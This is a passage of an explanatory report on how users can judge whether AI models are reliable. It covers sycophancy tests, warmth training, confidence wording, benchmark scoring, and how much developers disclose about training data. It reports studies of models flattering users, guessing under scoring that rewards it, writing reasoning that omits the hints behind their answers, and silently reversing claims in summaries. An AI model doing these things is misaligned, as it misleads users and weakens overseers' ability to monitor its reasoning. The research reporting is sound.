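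Most such research is done through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers call a model from their own software. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 of the pairs through both the APIs and the consumer chatbots in May 2026.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer chatbot | Most that being cleared by the chatbot can multiply the odds of being in the right |
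|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 2.2 |

The last column is 1 divided by the share in the column before it, and is the same kind of limit as the earlier one for the Reddit posts. The calculation treats the forum's verdicts as correct, but Klem and Peters rightly warn against taking them as objective moral truth.

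Three of the four models cleared both sides much more often in the consumer chatbot than through the API, while DeepSeek did the reverse. The study was not designed to find out why. A published score for a model may therefore be a poor guide to the product of the same name, and it makes sense for users to run the test in the chatbot they use. The results were fairly repeatable, and 91 per cent of the pairs had the same outcome in all three runs.

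A user can do this by writing the dispute as the other person would, starting a new conversation and comparing the verdicts. Retelling the story fairly is difficult. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project that audited the benchmark, Wang found that 52 per cent of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. If a woman retells a quarrel as her brother would and leaves out the money he never repaid, an assistant that sides with him may only be responding to the facts she gave it. The safest method is to keep every fact and change only who is speaking.

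In real quarrels, unlike the benchmark's, sometimes nobody has done wrong, so an assistant that clears both people may be correct. Users can instead ask which person is more to blame. If the assistant each time names whoever isn't telling the story, its answers contradict each other. The benchmark's score also misses models that blame both narrators, which is just as inconsistent. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because failure shows that the verdict depends on who is asking, while a model that passes may still be consistently wrong. None of these studies had users run the test themselves, so it is unknown whether people would do it fairly or change their minds afterwards.

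### Checking a sample of answers

For questions with known answers, a user can build her own small record of an assistant's accuracy. Suppose the traveller checks 30 answers against timetables and official websites and finds no errors. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem.

If the assistant were wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 30 right answers in a row would be 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent, so a clean sample would not be surprising. If it were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance would be 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent. The error rate at which the chance is exactly 5 per cent is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

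*upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n), or roughly 3 ÷ n*

where *n* is the number of checked answers, all of them right. For 30 answers the limit is 9.5 per cent, so her sample is still compatible with an error in about every tenth answer. Ten clean checks leave a limit of 26 per cent, 100 leave 3 per cent, and it takes about 300 to get down to 1 per cent. If one of the 30 answers turns out to be wrong, the limit rises to about 15 per cent.

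These limits apply to later questions only if those questions resemble the ones she checked, and people tend to check what is easy to check. If 20 of her 30 answers were about train times and 10 about visas, the limit for visas alone is 26 per cent, and a mistake about a visa could end her journey. She should also choose which answers to check at random, such as by rolling a die and checking whenever it shows a six. If she checks only the answers that look suspicious, she will miss the wrong ones that look right, which are most likely to mislead her. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count as a check, since many models abandon correct answers when asked this.

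The model must also have stayed the same. GPT-4o's unannounced update showed how quickly a sample can go out of date, and researchers have the same problem. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, between two rounds of Klem and Peters' data collection. The researchers kept their results comparable by having their software select the older model.

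The traveller can keep ten questions with known answers and ask them again from time to time. If a bad update has raised the error rate on such questions to 20 per cent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten answers will be wrong. If the rate has risen only to 5 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent, so a set this small will more likely than not miss a slight decline.

### Questions with no answer to check against

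Many of the questions people ask assistants have no established answer to check against. People can't look up whether they should apologise to a friend, leave a marriage or forgive a brother, and the outcome seldom shows whether the advice was right. The same is true of disputes over values, such as how much freedom to give a teenager. A user who has seen an assistant get 300 train times right has learned almost nothing about how good its advice is on such matters.

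Users may still be able to check parts of the advice. A man deciding whether to quit his job can look up his notice period and work out how long his savings would last. Someone who asks an assistant whether a friend is still hurt can ask the friend instead, since the friend knows the answer and the assistant has read only one side of the story.

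## Whether tone, stated confidence or an explanation shows that an answer is right

Checking an answer takes time, so users will never check most of what an assistant writes. They judge those answers by how they sound. A friendly tone, a confident manner and a good explanation can all reassure them, but each is evidence that an answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

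### Friendlier models made more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to write more warmly and compared their mistakes before and after. The models were GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies with more empathy and validation while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They used no reward signal and did not set out to teach errors or agreement.

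The warm models were less accurate on all four tests. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the test. Warmth training raised these rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models will say, for example, that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, while a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

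The difference between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several separate regressions, so a one-point difference between two rows means little. The effect of sadness is large enough to matter, but anger and happiness did not detectably change the gap. A person who tells a warm model that she is feeling low and then asks about her medication may get a worse answer than someone who only asks about the medication.

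Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

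For the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the choice of conversations explains the warm models' higher error rates. The warm and cold replies may still have differed in ways besides warmth. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, also produced more errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

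The experiment does not show that every friendly assistant is less reliable, since commercial developers may train for warmth more carefully, for instance by also rewarding accuracy. But it does give a reason not to treat friendliness as a sign of reliability. People may be inclined to do so, since the users in Naveed and Fain's experiment trusted the default persona more than the one that best withstood pressure. For four of the five models, training for warmth hardly changed the MMLU score, so users could not have detected the loss of reliability from a published score.

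Tone is even less useful for judging a single answer. Suppose a user thinks she is equally likely to have an original model that errs on 20 per cent of questions or a warm version that errs on 27.4 per cent. If a friendly tone shows her that she has the warm version, she should lower her estimate that an answer is right from about 76 per cent to 73. But that lower estimate applies to all the model's answers. If the assistant is just as friendly when it is wrong as when it is right, she can't use its tone to work out which answers to doubt.

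### The gap between a model's probabilities and a reader's belief

An answer's wording might be a better guide to whether it is right, because an assistant can write "I'm certain" in one place and "I'm not sure" in another. These phrases are informative only if the choice between them depends on something in the model that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

A language model computes a probability for each possible continuation of a text, including each option in a multiple-choice question. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the chosen option as a measure of the model's internal confidence. For questions with a short written answer, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true". They then showed people the answer with the model's ordinary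 explanation, but not the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The results later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

One measure of success is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers of its explanations |
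|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained much information about which answers were right, but most of it did not reach readers. Readers also generally overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the full range of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right, and people who expected an assistant's usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among readers of GPT-3.5's explanations, those who thought they knew the subject were not detectably better at telling them apart.

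In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Their confidence closely followed this wording. They also believed long explanations (typically 115 words from GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare statements. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence.

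Length can be a weak cue that an answer is right. In the warmth experiment, each additional 100 characters went with 0.32 percentage points fewer errors, so an answer 100 words longer would be wrong about 2 percentage points less often. Users could not notice so small a difference, and a developer whose raters like long answers could easily remove it.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings from the second experiment where it did, such as those for "I am not sure" when the model had given its answer a low probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were more accurate, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers reanalysed existing ratings and did not test a new assistant, but the improvement required no change to the model's answers.

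Better wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Knowing which answers are doubtful is much more useful to someone who can look them up or ask an expert.

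It is uncertain why the wording doesn't follow the probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that raters prefer detailed explanations, so training on their preferences makes explanations too convincing. Another possibility is that once a model has written an answer, the likeliest continuation may be text that supports it, whatever the answer's original probability. They tested neither idea, and both could be true. The models are also several generations old, so the gap could be quite different in size in current assistants.

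### Tests that reward guessing

An assistant expresses doubt most clearly by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, but their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

 

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

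Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some human exams do. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and a mistake costs *L* points, then

*expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L*

Declining scores zero, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when it is more than *t* likely to be right, the penalty should be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75 per cent, that is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for this case, which is a slip.)

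Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100, and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One declines to answer those 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 52 |
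| 3 | 75% | 70 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 70 | −140 |

Under the usual scoring, the guessing model ranks higher, although nearly a quarter of its answers are wrong and all of the other model's answers are right. Something similar happened on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the work, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made many fewer errors.

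The *Nature* version also reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models declined more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three right answers for every wrong one, so less than 75 per cent of the answers they gave were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75 per cent. On hard trivia, at least, an assistant's decision to answer is weak evidence that it has good grounds.

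The arithmetic establishes an incentive, but not how strongly it shapes any particular model. Benchmark scores influence which models and methods developers choose, but developers can reward honest doubt in training whatever the benchmarks do. Some false answers also originate earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's rate of false answers about arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong. Users therefore have reason to be more suspicious of obscure details, but they can't look up how often a fact appears in an undisclosed corpus.

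### Hedging as a style

A model that expresses doubt may only be imitating the way people write. For *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. They gave it no post-training, so any hedging it produced came from the corpus.

Chen and colleagues found that the model's probabilities distinguished real history from invented history. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, averaged 31 for 92 descriptions of real events and 75 for 92 invented ones, such as an order from a Tang emperor to conquer the Arab Empire. The model's writing did not reflect this distinction, with phrases of doubt appearing in 8.3 per cent of its responses to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5 per cent of its responses to unfamiliar ones.

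The likely reason is a convention in the old texts, where officials often open with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed and confident answer. The model apparently learned to use the formula where such officials would have used it. Although the formula literally claims ignorance, a hedge from this model made it more likely that the question was of a familiar kind.

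This is a small study. Its model has 318 million parameters, while the largest open model in the warmth experiment has about 220 times as many. The comparison of hedging rates uses seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive rather than definitive. They also found no useful expression of doubt in seven English and Japanese models, but the largest of those had only 1.56 billion parameters, and none of the eight models was an assistant.

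The study matters for assistants mainly because useful hedging probably has to come from post-training, which can make hedging more or less useful. Chen and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state confidence levels that matched its accuracy well, and moderately well on new kinds of question. But the 2025 survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that human annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference.

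The wording of a hedge also affects readers. In an experiment with 404 people by Kim and colleagues (also described by Chen and colleagues), answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system and made their own answers more accurate. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Rewording an assistant's hedges could therefore remove most of their benefit.

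### Explanations that leave out the cause

An explanation can contain more evidence than an expression of doubt because it gives reasons a reader can consider. Many readers also take it as an account of how the assistant arrived at its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain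 the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made mentions more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one test and 20 per cent on another.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found similar omissions in a different task. They asked 22 versions of language models to summarise short documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents came in 940 pairs with nearly identical text, where one document's claim was consistent with what models have learned and the other's contradicted it. A summary should report what the document claims, true or not, but every model did so less often when the claim contradicted its training, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points.

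Preference training made the changes more common and harder to see. For documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of summaries by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that were faithful to the source fell from 90.9 per cent after training on example answers to 36.3 per cent after preference training. Summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent, while those that only hedged it rose from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent. A journalist who used such a model to summarise a pamphlet she suspected of spreading falsehoods might conclude that the pamphlet was accurate.

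Asking for reasoning first did not reliably reveal the change. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning covered the document's structure or style but not whether the claim was true. For the largest Llama model, reasoning widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. DeepSeek-V3 did better, and its reasoning was neutral about the source 81.3 per cent of the time. Omissions like these also limit what developers can learn by monitoring a model's reasoning text.

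The gap does not measure how often models mislead people, because Zahraei and colleagues count refusals and added corrections as failures, and users can see both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on the sensitive documents it refused 46.6 per cent of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3 per cent of the time. The researchers also link part of the effect to safety training that discourages models from repeating harmful claims, which is a different aim from pleasing the user.

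An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the reader can check its steps. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, goes through the word letter by letter and finds one. Anyone can follow that count, and it is right whether or not it describes what happened inside the network. Readers can also check a calculation, a proof or a quotation with a page number, but they benefit only if they do the check. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, invented quotations misled readers who had little time to check them.

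### Training that would make confidence informative

The model's internal probabilities were the most informative signal in these experiments, but chat products generally don't show them. Users can get some of the same information by asking a question twice in separate conversations. Kalai and colleagues had each of their four models answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also discarded some right answers, and it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

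Developers could make stated confidence more informative by rewarding it directly. Suppose a model must give a probability *q* with each answer, and training subtracts the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Statisticians call this penalty the Brier score. If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, then

*expected penalty = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²*

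The average penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 70 per cent confidence gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30.

The penalty is also lower when stated confidence separates good answers from doubtful ones. A model that gets all of its easy questions right and 60 per cent of an equal number of hard ones could accurately state 80 per cent confidence in every answer, with an average penalty of 0.16. If it stated 100 per cent on the easy questions and 60 per cent on the hard ones, the average penalty would fall to 0.12, and users could see which answers to check.

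Approval could still distort the result. If raters like confident answers, their ratings act as a bonus that grows with the stated confidence, *q*. With a bonus of *b* × *q*, the best value for the model to state rises from the real chance of being right, *p*, to *p* + *b* ÷ 2, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. A bonus of 0.2 would make every stated confidence below 100 per cent ten points too high. A user who knew this could subtract the ten points, and one who did not could estimate the error by comparing the stated confidence with her own record of right and wrong answers. Neither could distinguish between answers with a real chance of 90 per cent or more, because the model would state 100 per cent for all of them.

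## How much developers disclose about training data

Users who can't judge an answer by its wording can rely instead on the assistant's record, usually its published test scores. How informative a score is depends on what was in the model's training data, which often only the developer knows. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 test questions right, and its developer reports that 300 of the questions were in the training data and that the model got 285 of those right. The model therefore got 515 of the other 700 right, so its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is probably nearer 74 per cent than 80. If the developer publishes only the overall score, nobody outside the company can make this correction.

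### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is part of an annual series, the most thorough count of what companies publish. It scored 13 companies, each on its flagship foundation model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models that assistants run on. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use afterwards.

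A company earns a point when it publishes enough detail to meet an indicator's definition. The point on data size requires the amount of each kind of data, such as text or images, to at least one significant figure. The point on subject matter requires proportions, such as the shares of news and code, and "internet data" is too vague to count.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. They compiled reports on six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

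The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The fall in the average score from 58 to about 40 probably exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

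Some companies, however, published less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies approached that submitted a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

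Training data is one of the topics companies disclose least about. The table shows the share of points that eight of the 13 companies earned on two groups of data indicators.

| Company | How it acquired its data (12 indicators) | Size, content and outside access (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
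| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

IBM accounts for much of the 15 per cent, and the other 12 companies average 8 per cent. Eight companies earned no points in that column, meaning they did not even disclose how much data they had used. IBM was the only company to describe its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to let outside bodies such as auditors see it.

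None of the 13 companies, including IBM, met the indicator on overlap between training data and test questions. The requirement is demanding, because a company must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured the overlap. But 12 of the 13 publish such results, and only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

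IBM's disclosures give outsiders a better chance of finding out why its model makes mistakes. But the Index measures openness, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its model is more accurate than OpenAI's.

### What happens to disclosure when a new version comes out

The Index tracks companies, and its changing criteria make years hard to compare. In October 2026, Islam and Zaman instead compared individual releases using a fixed set of 24 Index indicators relevant to pretraining. They scored 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is a release or several variants that the developer documented together. They used ChatGPT to draft the scores, and both researchers checked each one against the documents.

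The audit includes no closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. It compares 27 open-weight entries, whose developers released the weights but little of the material behind them, with 14 open-source entries, whose developers also released training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce it. On average, the open-weight entries met 5.19 of the 24 criteria and the open-source entries met 16.07. The lowest open-source score was 14 and the highest open-weight score was 10. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because releasing code and data earns a model points and also places it in the open-source group. The open-weight average is more informative than the gap, because people often assume that if anyone can download a model, anyone can also look up its origins.

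Islam and Zaman then compared each entry with the next in its family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. It is better evidence that documentation does not reliably improve as a family matures. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Equal totals can also include offsetting changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others.

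A developer can lose a point without withdrawing anything. It may have reused the same data without saying so, and Islam and Zaman gave credit for older documents only if the developer stated that they still applied. That rule is fair from the reader's side, because when a developer says nothing, someone looking up a new model can't tell whether the data changed.

Meta's Llama family shows what the scores mean in practice.

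| Release | What Meta published about the sources of the pretraining data | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Seven named sources with their shares: 67% from CommonCrawl and 15% from C4 (both collections of web pages), 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from arXiv and 2% from Stack Exchange | 10 |
| Llama 2 | A new mix of publicly available sources | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Four categories with their shares: general knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, code 17%, multilingual 8% | 8 |

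A user who wants to know whether Llama 1's training data might have included a test built from Wikipedia articles can see that Wikipedia was in the corpus. For Llama 3.1, Meta says that half the corpus was "general knowledge", which could include Wikipedia, medical textbooks or forum posts in any proportion. The score recovered from 6 to 8 because Meta resumed describing how it had filtered and cleaned the data, but that description can't replace a list of sources.

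No entry in the audit, including the open-source ones, met the criterion on overlap between training data and tests, partly because the criterion allows no partial credit. For Llama 3.1, Meta looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both the training data and the test questions, and it published results for its main benchmarks. It got no point because it did not do this for every test it reported. Outsiders with enough time can measure the overlap for an open-source model because its training data is published. For most other models, they have to infer contamination from how the model behaves, as they did with the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

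### The European Union's required summaries

Disclosure was voluntary until recently. The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty, in Article 53(1)(d), began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

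Providers must use a six-page template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the broad types of data. The second lists the sources: public datasets, non-public datasets, material crawled from the web, users' data, synthetic data (text or images that another model generated) and anything else. In the third, the provider explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

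According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to enforce their rights, and should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The template reflects that purpose, so it is much more useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a company has copied her books than to a patient who wants to know whether to believe an answer. None of its three parts requires the developer to disclose how much weight it gave to users' approval in training.

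The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". *Just in time* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that providers need to disclose less about licensed data than about other kinds. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

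Companies were slow to comply. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, and in March Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. By late 2026, AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, and its members include two of the quality assessment's three authors. The prospect of fines seems to have increased compliance, though companies had also released many more models by then. The tracker cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

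The lab also lists 46 models that need a summary, according to its preliminary analysis, but for which it couldn't find one. They include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and four of IBM's Granite models. IBM has the best score on the Transparency Index, but it may not have met the legal duty for some of its newer models, or it may have put the summaries where specialists couldn't find them.

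The lab uses 242 checks to grade each summary it finds for transparency and usefulness. Transparency depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness on whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
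| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Most of the best grades went to small or publicly supported developers. The makers of the most widely used assistants mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a lower grade for usefulness. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that OpenAI followed the template's structure and lost points mainly for giving high-level information where the template encourages more detail. A provider can fill in the whole form and still give readers little they can use. The grades also apply only to the document. When a model's training data is secret, the evaluators cannot compare what the company wrote with what it used.

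### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary must cover, among other things, the data's sources, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

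xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general shortly before the law took effect. It relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) summarises the motion. xAI argued that the law was too vague, that it forced the company to share valuable data without compensation, and that it would "eviscerate" the protection of trade secrets.

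In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When courts become the regulator* (2026), and did not decide that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a filing described in Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California can enforce the law in the meantime.

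xAI has since published a European summary for Grok 4.5. This makes it harder to believe that any high-level summary would destroy its trade secrets, although California asks for some different items, and the European form allows rather vague answers.

### What a user could infer from the Grok 4.5 summary

A mother in Wales might ask Grok 4.5, in Welsh, how much of a medicine she can give her two-year-old. She would like to know whether the model was trained on much Welsh text, whether it was trained on reliable and current medical guidance, and whether its training data included questions from the medical tests it was scored on.

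In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compares xAI's summary of Grok 4.5's training data with other summaries he has collected. xAI chose the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and reported using all six of the template's source categories. Maynard finds that the answers about sources show differences between providers, but that the size bands often group very different models together.

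The mother can infer that the corpus was big and varied, and that it included users' data and machine-made text. She can infer little about how much Welsh it contained, because the same size band is compatible with very different amounts. If the corpus held 20 trillion tokens (an invented figure) and one token in 100,000 was Welsh, the model would have been trained on 200 million tokens of Welsh, or about 2,000 novels' worth. If one token in 10 million was Welsh, it would have been trained on about 20 novels' worth.

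Drawing a conclusion about the medicine is no easier. "Crawled from the web" covers both a national health service's dosing tables and a forum where parents share guesses. Even if xAI had reported that 3 per cent of the text was medical, she would not know how often the corpus mentioned this medicine. Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination suggests that this frequency matters, because models are least reliable about facts that rarely appear in their data.

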